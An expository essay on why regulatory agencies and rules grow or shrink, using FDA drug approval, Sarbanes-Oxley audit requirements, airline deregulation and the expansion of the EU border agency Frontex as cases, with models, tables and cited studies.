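If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, journalists can interview the victims. People also die when it delays a good drug, but their families usually don't know that the drug could have saved them. Officials who want to avoid criticism will therefore worry more about dangerous approvals than about delays.

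Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new drug is dangerous, in which case approving it now would kill 1,000 people. If it is safe, it would save 200 lives a year. Another year of tests would settle the question:

expected deaths from approving now: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

expected deaths from waiting a year: 0.95 × 200 = 190

Approving the drug now is better for patients. But if the public blames the agency for only one in five of the 190 deaths caused by delay, officials will count only 38 deaths and prefer to wait.

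Waiting can also be sensible for an agency that gives both kinds of death equal weight. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled drug approval as a decision about when to stop collecting evidence. Approval is hard to reverse, while a delayed drug can still be approved later. The harm that reviewers observe in trials up to time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ is the size of that variation. Reviewers can estimate μ by dividing the harm they have seen by the elapsed time. The typical error in that estimate is σ ÷ √t, so they need four times as long to halve it. In the model, the agency approves a drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

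The model explains why the agency waits, but not why it would demand more evidence over the decades. A likely reason is that a disaster gives officials a good argument for adding a test, while no comparable event gives them a reason to drop one. An official who drops a test is blamed if something goes wrong and gets little credit if patients receive drugs sooner. The FDA gave the boards that review experiments the same incentive because, according to Melnick, it checked the studies they had approved but never those they had turned down.

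Average review times lengthened from about seven months before 1962 to about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992, according to Olson (2002). But a shortage of reviewers may explain part of the increase. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff.

### The drugs that never arrived

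The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 amendments in a 1973 study. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before:

| Years | New chemical entities per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 |
| 1955–58 | 42 |
| 1959–62 | 44 |
| 1963–66 | 17 |
| 1967–70 | 15 |

Peltzman then used a model of the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the model predicted 41 a year, while the actual average was about 16. He concluded that the law had harmed patients more than it had helped them, because few of the missing drugs would have been useless.

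Many of the drugs sold before the law did not work, however. The FDA later reviewed products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, and found about 30% of them ineffective. Other things also changed in the early 1960s. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. The comparison is imperfect because British regulators had tightened their own rules after thalidomide, but it suggests that the 1962 law caused a substantial part of the American decline, though not all of it.

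Peltzman's figures also pose a problem for Carpenter's argument. If officials were already judging effectiveness in the 1950s, the number of new drugs should have started to fall before 1962, but it was still rising. The law may have added more to the agency's power than Carpenter allows, or thalidomide may have made both companies and reviewers more cautious.

### Whether drug companies steer the agency

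The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a theory known as capture. Large firms can afford long trials and delays that would ruin a small competitor. The 1962 amendments did reduce innovation more at small companies than at large ones, and large companies get faster approvals.

Carpenter showed that large firms would get faster approvals even if they had no political influence. Reviewers know more about a company that has submitted many drugs, so they have less to learn by waiting. In his model this makes approval faster even for a familiar company with a below-average safety record. Faster approvals for large firms are therefore poor evidence of capture, although the model does not rule it out.

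Capture also poorly explains the FDA's history before the 1990s, because drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the agency's new powers. The case for capture became stronger after 1992, when companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews. Congress renewed the arrangement in 1997 and 2002, according to *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*. Carpenter and colleagues found that the amount of funding affected review times much more than its source did. But faster review is only one way to favour a company, and Carpenter later supported ending the contractual link between the fees and the agency's performance.

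### Work that agencies refuse

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy* that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about money. They want a task that is clearly theirs, that their staff know how to do, and that few people oppose. They tend to avoid work that differs from their main mission or would make enemies. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents. The bureau took on drug cases only in 1982, ten years after his death.

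The FDA avoided regulating cigarettes for most of the twentieth century, telling Congress that it had no authority over them unless a company made health claims. This position had good legal grounds, but regulating cigarettes would also have endangered the agency's reputation. Its system relied on finding products safe, and it could neither approve cigarettes as safe nor easily ban something that tens of millions of people used. The FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. Congress granted the authority in 2009, under a separate standard that did not require the agency to call cigarettes safe.

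Officials can also protect a reputation by saying nothing. In a 2013 article, Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom reported that Israel's banking regulator tended to stay silent when public criticism concerned subjects where its reputation was strong or that were outside its remit, and to respond where its reputation was weaker. Maor had argued in 2010 that concern for its reputation also influenced whether the FDA claimed authority over new technologies.

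The FDA neglected even some work that was clearly its job. Melnick reports that it paid much less attention to drugs after approval than before. The scientists who ran trials had more prestige in the agency than those who tracked side effects, and they were reluctant to admit that a drug they had approved was dangerous. After studies linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, the FDA responded cautiously, and Merck itself withdrew the drug in 2004. More monitoring would have meant more staff and a wider role, but would also have exposed the agency's mistakes.

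Carpenter's theory predicts that an agency will take on a new task when the task uses skills it is already admired for, and when the public would blame it for a failure even if it had declined. Control of drug trials met both conditions. The theory predicts that an agency will refuse a task when failure is likely and easy to see, when the work is unfamiliar, or when the agency would have to offend one important audience to please another, as with cigarettes. These predictions are useful only if researchers can identify the important audiences in advance. Otherwise they can explain almost any decision afterwards as an attempt to protect a reputation.

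### AIDS activists and user fees

In the 1980s people with AIDS drew attention to the deaths caused by the FDA's delays. They knew which drugs were in trials, and they protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988. One person quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* says that officials had been so focused on safety that "they were protecting people to death". The agency let some patients take experimental drugs earlier and approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in under four months. Carpenter found in a 2002 study that drugs for other diseases also tended to get approval faster when the disease had more press coverage or a wealthier patient group. This is some of the best evidence for his theory, because officials became less cautious when caution started to harm their reputation.

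In 1992 Congress agreed to let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had to complete 90% of its reviews within 6 months for important new drugs and within 12 months, later 10, for others. The pressure to speed up made the agency larger. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

The deadlines changed which mistakes officials tried to avoid. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines were in force, an important new drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth.

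Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Compared with drugs approved at other times, their odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind were 3.3 times as high, and their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were nearly seven times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure depends on a small number of drugs. FDA staff had disputed a similar study in 2008. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the deadlines might do more good than harm, because patients get effective drugs sooner.

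Carpenter thought officials feared criticism for missing a deadline more than they feared losing money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The two motives are hard to separate, since missed deadlines could also have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The FDA has lost more than 3,000 employees under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025. Beasley reports in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* that the agency's main drug-review centre had six leaders in the eighteen months after January 2025. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and in November the administration withdrew its nominee to replace him.

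Political appointees also intervened in individual decisions. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then a senior official, told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The agency approved the vaccine a month later with unusual restrictions. Brenner also helped run a programme that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favoured, and she became acting commissioner on 30 November 2026. The health department denies that politics has replaced science in the agency's decisions.

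A good reputation did not prevent any of this. Rozansky (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* that confidence in the FDA as a source of health information fell significantly during 2025. Most of that fall came after the new administration took office, so lost public trust is unlikely to have been the main reason for the cuts. Carpenter wrote in 2010 that the agency's reputation and power had already "waned appreciably", so a defender of his theory could answer that it had been vulnerable for years. But Melnick thought the theory did little to explain that earlier decline either.

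The theory better explains what happened next. Drug companies wanted a competent and predictable regulator, and the head of their biotechnology trade group compared the cuts to a wrecking ball. In June 2026 the FDA started announcing plans to fill 2,200 jobs. It had kept up its pace of drug approvals until at least July, but *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that it still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November.

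The FDA's legal powers have survived much better than its independence. Companies still need its approval to sell a new drug, so politicians have a reason to control the agency rather than abolish its powers. An administration that can influence approvals can delay a vaccine it distrusts or speed up a drug it likes. Carpenter's theory helps explain how the agency's scientists gained the freedom to make these decisions, but the agency's legal power to make them does not depend on whether those scientists are trusted.

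## Audit rules after Enron and the airline regulator that was abolished

Private firms can also come to depend on a crisis law if it creates work for them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, gave auditors a lot of new work. Congress and regulators have since excused many smaller companies, but the main requirements are still in force. But Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge, even though the board also had rich and well-organised defenders.

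### What section 404 costs

The most disputed part of the act is section 404. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the office that investigates spending for Congress, describes it in detail. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess every year whether its internal controls, the checks that catch errors and fraud in its accounts, work. Under 404(b), an outside auditor must test those controls and give a separate opinion. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and sets their standards. The board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

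The SEC (2003) estimated that the new reports would cost each company $91,000, with about $56,000 going to staff time and $35,000 to outside fees. It warned that the first year might cost more. Two years later, Financial Executives International, an association of company finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. According to the magazine CFO, many companies ridiculed the SEC's estimate.

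The comparison is a little unfair to the SEC. Its estimate covered the managers' work but not the auditor's opinion, which accounted for $1.30 million of the surveyed cost. The companies in the survey were also large, with average sales of about $5 billion. But even without the auditor's opinion, the cost was $3.06 million, more than thirty times the estimate. Companies also underestimated the work. According to *The costs of compliance*, 83 companies surveyed in May 2003 expected to spend 6,000 hours on it on average, far fewer than companies reported in a later survey.

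In the 2005 survey, about 70% of the first-year cost went to auditors, consultants and other outsiders. Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells help with compliance, started in 2002 with hundreds of former employees of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. A law that requires outside checks, whether of company accounts or of AI models, creates an industry with a reason to defend the law.

It is unclear whether the cost is still growing. One company director told GAO that auditors spent 8,000 hours testing controls at his company in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012, and he blamed the Oversight Board's demands. Board officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right if inspectors now expect more evidence under the same standard. But audit fees did not change significantly between 2019 and 2023 in GAO's sample of 98 companies, so the director's experience may be unusual.

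### Path dependence and policy feedback

Path dependence means that early choices make it harder to change course later. In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson illustrated it with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from a half to two-thirds. After many draws the proportion of red balls settles at a stable level, which could be almost anything and depends most on the first few draws.

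Pierson borrowed from the economist Brian Arthur four reasons why a choice can become more attractive the longer people stick with it:

| Source of increasing returns | How it works | Example from section 404 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | People have already paid to get started. | Companies have documented their controls and bought software. |
| Learning | People get better with practice. | Auditors know what to test, and companies know what to prepare. |
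| Coordination | A choice is worth more when others make it too. | Investors can compare companies that report in the same way. |
| Adaptive expectations | People plan on the choice lasting. | Students train for careers in internal audit. |

Set-up costs alone can turn an opponent of a rule into a supporter. Suppose a rule costs a company $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to follow, and saves it $1.4 million a year through fewer errors and cheaper borrowing. Over the first five years, in millions:

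cost: 3 + (5 × 1) = 8

benefit: 5 × 1.4 = 7

The company should oppose the rule at first. But once it has spent the $3 million, the next five years under the rule will cost $5 million and bring in $7 million, so it should want to keep the rule.

This explains why companies would keep their controls if Congress repealed section 404, but not why they would keep paying for the auditor's opinion. GAO found that a company's audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost its exemption. Fees then stayed near the higher level, so an exemption saves money every year.

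The auditor's opinion therefore needs support from groups other than the companies that pay for it. Pierson and others call it policy feedback when a policy creates groups, skills and expectations that then influence the politics of keeping it. Audit firms are such a group, and Sarbanes-Oxley gave them more income and a stronger reason to lobby.

### Auditors and investors

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted people to drink less, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and bootleggers profited by selling liquor while the shops were shut. Yandle thought many regulations lasted because they had both kinds of support.

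Both investors and audit firms have defended Section 404(b). In July 2026 the SEC was considering a proposal to exempt most companies from it. Americans for Financial Reform led 49 investors, unions and public interest groups in opposing the proposal, according to its *Letters to the Regulators* (2026). The audit firms' own association, the Center for Audit Quality, objected the same day that the exemptions were too broad, in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Internal auditors have defended a related rule. The New York Stock Exchange wants to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department, and Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC to refuse.

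The auditors' financial interest does not make them wrong, but the evidence that their opinions prevent bad accounts is mixed. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, auditors had warned in time about the controls at 34% of the companies that later had to correct their accounts, and had approved the controls at the rest. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, 2.5% of small exempt companies made serious corrections each year, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that needed an auditor's opinion. The rate was 4% for newly listed companies, which were also exempt, but young companies may make more mistakes anyway.

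Opponents are organised too. Frank Watanabe, who runs a biotechnology company, told Congress in June 2025 that the company had spent about $11 million on complying with section 404(b), roughly the cost of a large mid-stage drug trial (Bio.News, *Onerous 404(b) reporting requirements crushing small biotechs*). At the same hearing, the law professor Cunningham (2025) argued that the act had "ossified into a costly compliance architecture" and that Congress should reassess it but not abandon it.

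### The regulatory ratchet and the exemptions

The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described a "regulatory ratchet" in their 1982 book *Going by the Book*. They argued that rules on companies pile up, much as the FDA's tests did, because politicians add rules after each scandal and have no similar occasion to remove them.

American law on internal controls grew in much this way. Congress first required public companies to keep adequate controls in 1977, after it emerged that hundreds of them had paid bribes abroad. In 1991, after the collapse of many savings banks, it required auditors to report on the controls of large banks. Sarbanes-Oxley extended that requirement to public companies in general. Since then, however, section 404(b) has mostly shrunk:

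| Year | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Oversight Board | Simplified the audit of controls |
| 2010 | Congress | Permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares |
| 2012 | Congress | Exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Exempted companies with sales under $100 million and publicly held shares under $700 million |
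| 2026 | SEC (proposal) | Would exempt all companies with publicly held shares under $2 billion or less than five years of reporting |

The smallest companies never had to obtain an auditor's opinion, because the SEC kept postponing the requirement until Congress exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act. That act was Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis, so one crisis law reduced the reach of another. The 2012 exemption followed a long fall in the number of companies going public. Bardach and Kagan were therefore wrong if they meant that nothing can prompt politicians to loosen a rule, since a slump can do so, at least when the companies paying to comply are small and sympathetic.

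Exemptions can cost more than they save. The accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies had saved $388 million in audit fees by 2014, according to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*. They also estimated that companies lost $719 million in earnings because they wrongly reported that their controls were sound and so did not fix them.

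Investors have failed to stop the SEC from granting exemptions. In 2019 the Council of Institutional Investors argued that fraud was most likely at fast-growing companies with high share prices and low sales, the kind the SEC planned to exempt (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2019). The SEC exempted them the following year.

The 2026 proposal goes much further. According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), about 81% of public companies would need no auditor's opinion on their controls, though the others account for 93.5% of publicly held shares by value. This requirement is the part of section 404 that auditors profit from most directly. The law professor Georgiev (2026) calculates that the number of companies subject to it would fall by about 1,600, or 58%. The newly exempt companies would include GE Vernova, which has 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly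 held shares, because it has been a separate company for less than five years.

### The attempt to abolish the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board was nearly abolished in 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed moving its work to the SEC, and House Republicans put the plan into a large tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). That vote was mainly about taxes, so it is poor evidence of what members thought of the board.

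In early June, dozens of academics and former regulators wrote to senators to defend the board. They argued that the plan broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of bills that can pass the Senate with a simple majority (Ho, 2025, *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*). The Senate's adviser on procedure agreed on 19 June. The plan would then have needed 60 of the 100 votes, which Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, judged almost certainly out of reach. The board's defenders had chosen the right argument, but the Senate's rules mattered more, because they let 41 senators protect an agency that a majority would close.

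The rules did not protect the board from a change of leadership. Its chair, Erica Williams, who had campaigned against the plan, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was about to close the office that represented investors. The board has also proposed cancelling some quality standards from 2024, including one that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to check their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But in November it also created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026).

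### The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress put air fares and routes under federal control in 1938, when the airlines were losing money and wanted protection from competition. An airline needed permission from the regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, to open or drop a route or change a fare. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled flights between states, and approved none.

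The board had no power over flights within a single state, so people could see what fares might be like without it. In 1974 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as one of similar length from Boston to Washington. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised such comparisons in hearings the following year. President Ford, and later President Carter, supported deregulation.

Most large airlines and the unions opposed the change. They predicted ruinous competition and the loss of service to small towns. United, the largest airline, came out in favor of it in 1977, partly because the board had been giving new routes to its smaller rivals. That year Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board. Kahn approved deep discounts and made it easier for airlines to enter new routes. Traffic and profits rose in 1978, which made the predictions of ruin hard to believe.

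Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act that October by large majorities. The act immediately gave airlines wide freedom to set fares and ended the board's remaining control over fares in 1983. The board closed at the start of 1985, and the Department of Transportation took over what was left of its work. Kahn had argued for closing his own agency, the opposite of what Niskanen's budget-seeking official would do.

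In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk attributed the result mainly to ideas. Economists agreed almost unanimously that the board kept fares too high, and leading politicians of both parties adopted their argument, though few voters had asked for deregulation. Kennedy could present it as help for consumers during high inflation, and Ford as a cut in government. Derthick and Quirk also stressed that the board had started to deregulate before Congress acted, so airlines could no longer defend the old system by blocking a bill. Some came to prefer a law with a clear timetable to whatever Kahn might do next.

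Peltzman suggested another explanation in 1989. The board set fares but did not limit the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often, and half-empty planes used up much of the profit. By the 1970s, airlines had less profit to protect than it seemed. This may explain why United switched to supporting deregulation, but it does not explain what happened in trucking, which Derthick and Quirk also studied. Trucking companies held valuable licences, and both they and the Teamsters union opposed deregulation. They lost in 1980, after the regulator, as with the airlines, had already begun to loosen the rules itself.

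The political scientist Eric Patashnik found in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms passed by Congress last when they break up the old institutions and when people invest expecting the reform to stay. Airline deregulation met both conditions. Airlines that regretted it no longer had a board to ask for protection, and the survivors had spent heavily on hub airports that made sense only if they could choose their own routes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left in place the congressional committees that grant them, and Congress later restored many of the breaks.

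The 1978 act also created a small ratchet. To reassure small towns, Congress promised to subsidise flights to them for ten years. Congress extended the subsidy before it expired, and removed the expiry date in 1996.

### When beneficiaries can save a regulation

The airlines were at least as well organised as the audit firms, so organisation cannot explain why they lost. They still had a financial interest in regulation, but had lost the allies who defended it on public-interest grounds. By 1977 Ralph Nader's consumer movement and the American Conservative Union were both campaigning against the Civil Aeronautics Board, while investors and unions still support the auditors. Experts were also far more united against the board than they are against section 404.

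One reason may be that the airline regulator's cost was easier to see. Anyone could compare fares in California with fares elsewhere, but nobody can point to a fraud that an audit prevented. As with drug approval, politicians have more to fear from harm that people would notice. The failure of an exempt company would embarrass whoever had exempted it, whereas the main risk of cheap air travel was that some airlines would go bankrupt.

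Beneficiaries can also stop a legislature much more easily than a regulator. Auditors and investors need only 41 senators to block most bills, but the SEC can change its own definitions with a majority of its commissioners. Kahn used the same freedom at the Civil Aeronautics Board. Opponents of the 2026 proposal could still sue, and Georgiev doubts that Congress authorized the SEC to exempt so many companies.

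Europe's data protection officers have a similar pattern of support and exemption, although no single crisis produced them. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint someone to oversee how they use personal data. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members do this work, predicted in 2016 that the rule would require at least 28,000 officers. In 2019 it estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered one. The gap is smaller than it looks because one officer can serve many organisations.

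Germany had required such officers since the 1970s and kept a stricter rule of its own. In 2019 it raised that rule's threshold from 10 to 20 people regularly processing personal data in a company, despite protests from the officers' association. German legislators could make that change alone, but removing the European requirement would take a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

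## Frontex and the presentation of migration as a threat

Officials can influence how large a danger looks, and so how much power people think it requires. The European Union's border agency, Frontex, is a much-studied example. Its budget grew from about €6 million in 2005 to more than €1 billion in 2025, and most of the growth came after 2015, when about a million refugees and other migrants reached Europe by sea. Irregular crossings soon fell by more than 90%, but the agency kept growing. According to securitization theory, such growth results from the way officials present an issue as a threat to survival. The theory explains Frontex's expansion after 2015 better than it explains the agency's creation.

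### From coordinator to border force

The EU founded Frontex in 2004, and the agency opened in Warsaw the next year with a few dozen staff. It coordinated joint patrols, trained national border guards, analysed risks and helped governments organise deportation flights. Frontex had no border guards of its own and borrowed its ships and planes. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had suggested a European corps of border guards in 2002, but several governments did not want foreign officers policing their borders.

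Frontex had about 300 staff in December 2015, when the Commission proposed much wider powers. According to EMN Belgium's *New set of measures to manage the EU's external borders*, these included a reserve of guards, a right to intervene, operations outside the EU and a stronger role in returning migrants. The resulting law took only nine months to pass and required governments to keep 1,500 officers ready for Frontex to call on.

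In September 2018 the European Commission (2018) proposed a standing corps of 10,000 officers with "executive powers and their own equipment". They can check documents, refuse entry and carry weapons if the host country agrees. Under the 2019 law, the corps was to reach full strength by 2027. Frontex had about 750 staff of its own at the end of 2019 and almost 3,000 by October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026).

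| Year | Frontex's budget | Recorded irregular crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | under €100 million | more than 280,000 |
| 2015 | about €140 million | 1,822,177 |
| 2017 | about €280 million | about 204,000 |
| 2019 | about €330 million | 141,846 |
| 2021 | about €540 million | 200,101 |
| 2023 | about €850 million | about 385,000 |
| 2025 | over €1 billion | almost 178,000 |

All the crossing figures are Frontex's counts. The first three come from Migrants at Sea's *Highlights from Frontex Annual Risk Analysis 2015* (2015) and two Statista pages, *Illegal EU Border Crossings Have Plummeted* and *Number of illegal crossings between border-crossing points in the European Union*. The 2023 figure is derived from the 38% fall in 2024 reported in EMN Belgium's *Nearly 40% fewer irregular arrivals in the EU in 2024*. The 2025 budget comes from *Frontex takes command* (2026).

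Between 2015 and 2019, crossings fell by 92% while Frontex's budget more than doubled. Crossings fell again, by more than half, between 2023 and 2025, and the budget still rose. The budget had barely changed between 2010 and 2014, so its later growth does not simply continue an earlier trend.

Frontex's budget shrank once. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, crossings reached about 140,000 and the EU raised the budget to about €118 million. Crossings roughly halved the next year, and the budget fell back to about €90 million. It may have fallen because the EU had mostly added money for operations in 2011, whereas the laws it passed after 2015 set staffing targets for years ahead, regardless of how many boats arrived.

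Frontex's defenders can point out that crossings rose more than sixfold from 2014 to 2015. Its director, Hans Leijtens, called the 2025 fall "not an invitation to relax" in Frontex's *Irregular border crossings down 26% in 2025, Europe must stay prepared* (2026). An agency that must be ready for a sudden surge can't dismiss its officers after every quiet year. But this is a better argument for keeping Frontex at a steady size than for expanding it each year. Some of the growth also pays for new work, such as a system for screening visa-free travellers.

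The agency grew despite poor results and a scandal. EU auditors concluded in 2021 that it had not been effective enough at helping governments manage the borders. Its previous director, Fabrice Leggeri, resigned in 2022 after the EU's anti-fraud office investigated how managers had handled reports of pushbacks, in which border guards illegally force migrants back. Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict cuts, or at least a pause in growth.

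### The plan for 30,000 officers

In 2023 the Commission reviewed the law on Frontex and found "no immediate need for a revision", as Streppel recounts in *Frontex mandate review 2026*, a critical history for the civil liberties group Statewatch. Less than a year later, in July 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a Frontex corps of 30,000.

The formal proposal came on 27 October 2026. That May, tens of thousands of migrants had forced their way into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, according to TVP World's *EU to strengthen Frontex in migration crackdown*. In a press release reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026), the Commission described its crisis-response plans as partly a lesson from Ceuta. But von der Leyen had announced the size of the force almost two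 years before the events in Ceuta, so they can't have been the original reason for it.

The promised tripling is also smaller than it sounds, because 17,000 of the roughly 30,000 officers would be a reserve of national border guards, who would keep doing their ordinary jobs until Frontex needed them. Frontex would double its own staff to about 6,000 and keep the 7,000 officers that governments already lend it. The Commission wants €11.8 billion for the agency from 2028 to 2034, or about €1.7 billion a year.

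The proposed powers may matter more than the numbers. Frontex could deport people from one non-EU country to another, which the present law forbids. It would also get a centre for monitoring social media and a force that could deploy within 24 hours. Euronews' *Planned overhaul of Frontex sparks backlash in Brussels* (2026) reports warnings about surveillance and fundamental rights. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the law. Irregular crossings fell by another 29% in the first ten months of 2026, to almost 110,000, according to Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 29%* (2026).

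### How an issue becomes a security threat

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argued that calling something a matter of security is an act, much as making a promise is, because saying it changes what people are allowed to do. The Commission's proposal of December 2015 shows how the parts of the theory fit together:

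| Part of the theory | Meaning | The proposal of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Whoever names the threat | The European Commission |
| Referent object | The thing said to be threatened | Free movement within Europe, and internal security |
| Audience | The people who have to accept the claim | National governments and the European Parliament |
| Extraordinary measure | A step outside the normal rules | Sending officers to a country that has not asked for them |

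Buzan and his colleagues call a speech that presents something as a threat a "securitizing move". It is only an attempt, which succeeds if the audience accepts it and so tolerates measures that would otherwise break the rules. They thought success more likely when the speaker has authority and the threat resembles ones people already fear.

The audience accepted only part of the 2015 proposal. The Parliament passed the law by 483 votes to 181, but national governments moved the power to order an intervention from the Commission to themselves. They also did not let Frontex send officers into a country against its will, although the country's neighbours may bring back checks on their borders with it. The law went through the EU's ordinary procedure, so it is at most a partial securitization by the strict standard of 1998.

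The 2019 law fits even less well, because the Commission proposed 10,000 officers in a year when, according to Frontex's *Risk Analysis for 2019* (2019), crossings were at their lowest level in five years. Buzan and his colleagues did allow for institutionalized threats, which no longer need a dramatic speech to be treated as urgent. They noted that in the Netherlands, mentioning dykes already implies urgency. European politicians may have come to talk about the external border in the same way after 2015.

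### Routine practices and data

The sociologist Didier Bigo and the political scientist Jef Huysmans doubted that dramatic speeches matter so much. In an influential 2002 article, Bigo argued that police, border guards, intelligence officers and the companies that supply them make migration a security issue through their daily work. They compete for money and influence, and their statistics and databases make their fears look like expert knowledge. Huysmans's *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006) similarly emphasised routine tools such as visas and fingerprinting. On this view, nobody has to declare an emergency for migration to become a security issue. If the officials who handle asylum seekers are mostly police, using police databases, asylum will come to look like a police matter.

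Frontex's statistics are an example of how the agency presents migration as a threat. It collected monthly figures from member states from September 2007, and its *Annual Risk Analysis 2010* (2010) lists six key indicators of illegal migration. One is the number of asylum applications, although applying for asylum is legal. A note in its *Risk Analysis for 2023/2024* (2023) explains that "illegal border-crossing" may include people who intend to apply for asylum.

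The crossing figures also count detections, so one person can appear several times. In 2015 many people entered the EU in Greece, left for the western Balkans and re-entered in Hungary or Croatia. But the Commission's factsheet *A European Border and Coast Guard* stated that an estimated 1.5 million "persons" had crossed illegally between January and November. The number was probably Frontex's count of detections. If so, dropping the definition made the figure more alarming, even if nobody meant to exaggerate.

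Bigo also described a "security continuum", in which officials treat terrorism, crime and migration as parts of a single problem. The 2018 proposal was one step in that direction, since it extended the agency's tasks to countering terrorism (Tammikko, 2019, *Proposed Frontex reform and its impact*). Frontex now uses almost the same language as Bigo, writing in its *Risk Analysis for 2026/2027* (2026) that border risks form a "continuum between the internal and external security of the EU".

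### What researchers found before 2015

Christina Boswell, a political scientist, found in a 2007 article that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 largely did not lead Europe to treat migration as a threat to survival. Politicians briefly linked migration with terrorism, but the link did not come to dominate debate or policy on migration. She suggested that governments had reasons to avoid it, because employers wanted foreign workers and because a government that promises complete control of its borders will probably fail. Migration control had more influence on counter-terrorism, as counter-terrorism officials borrowed its tools. An EU law passed in 2013 clearly widened the use of one such tool by letting police search the fingerprints of asylum seekers.

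Andrew Neal reached a similar conclusion about Frontex itself in 2009. In December 2001, EU leaders said that better border management would help fight terrorism. By the time they created the agency almost three years later, the urgency had gone, and the plans were mostly about coordination and managing risk. Neal therefore thought that Bigo and Huysmans explained the agency's origins better than the 1998 theory did.

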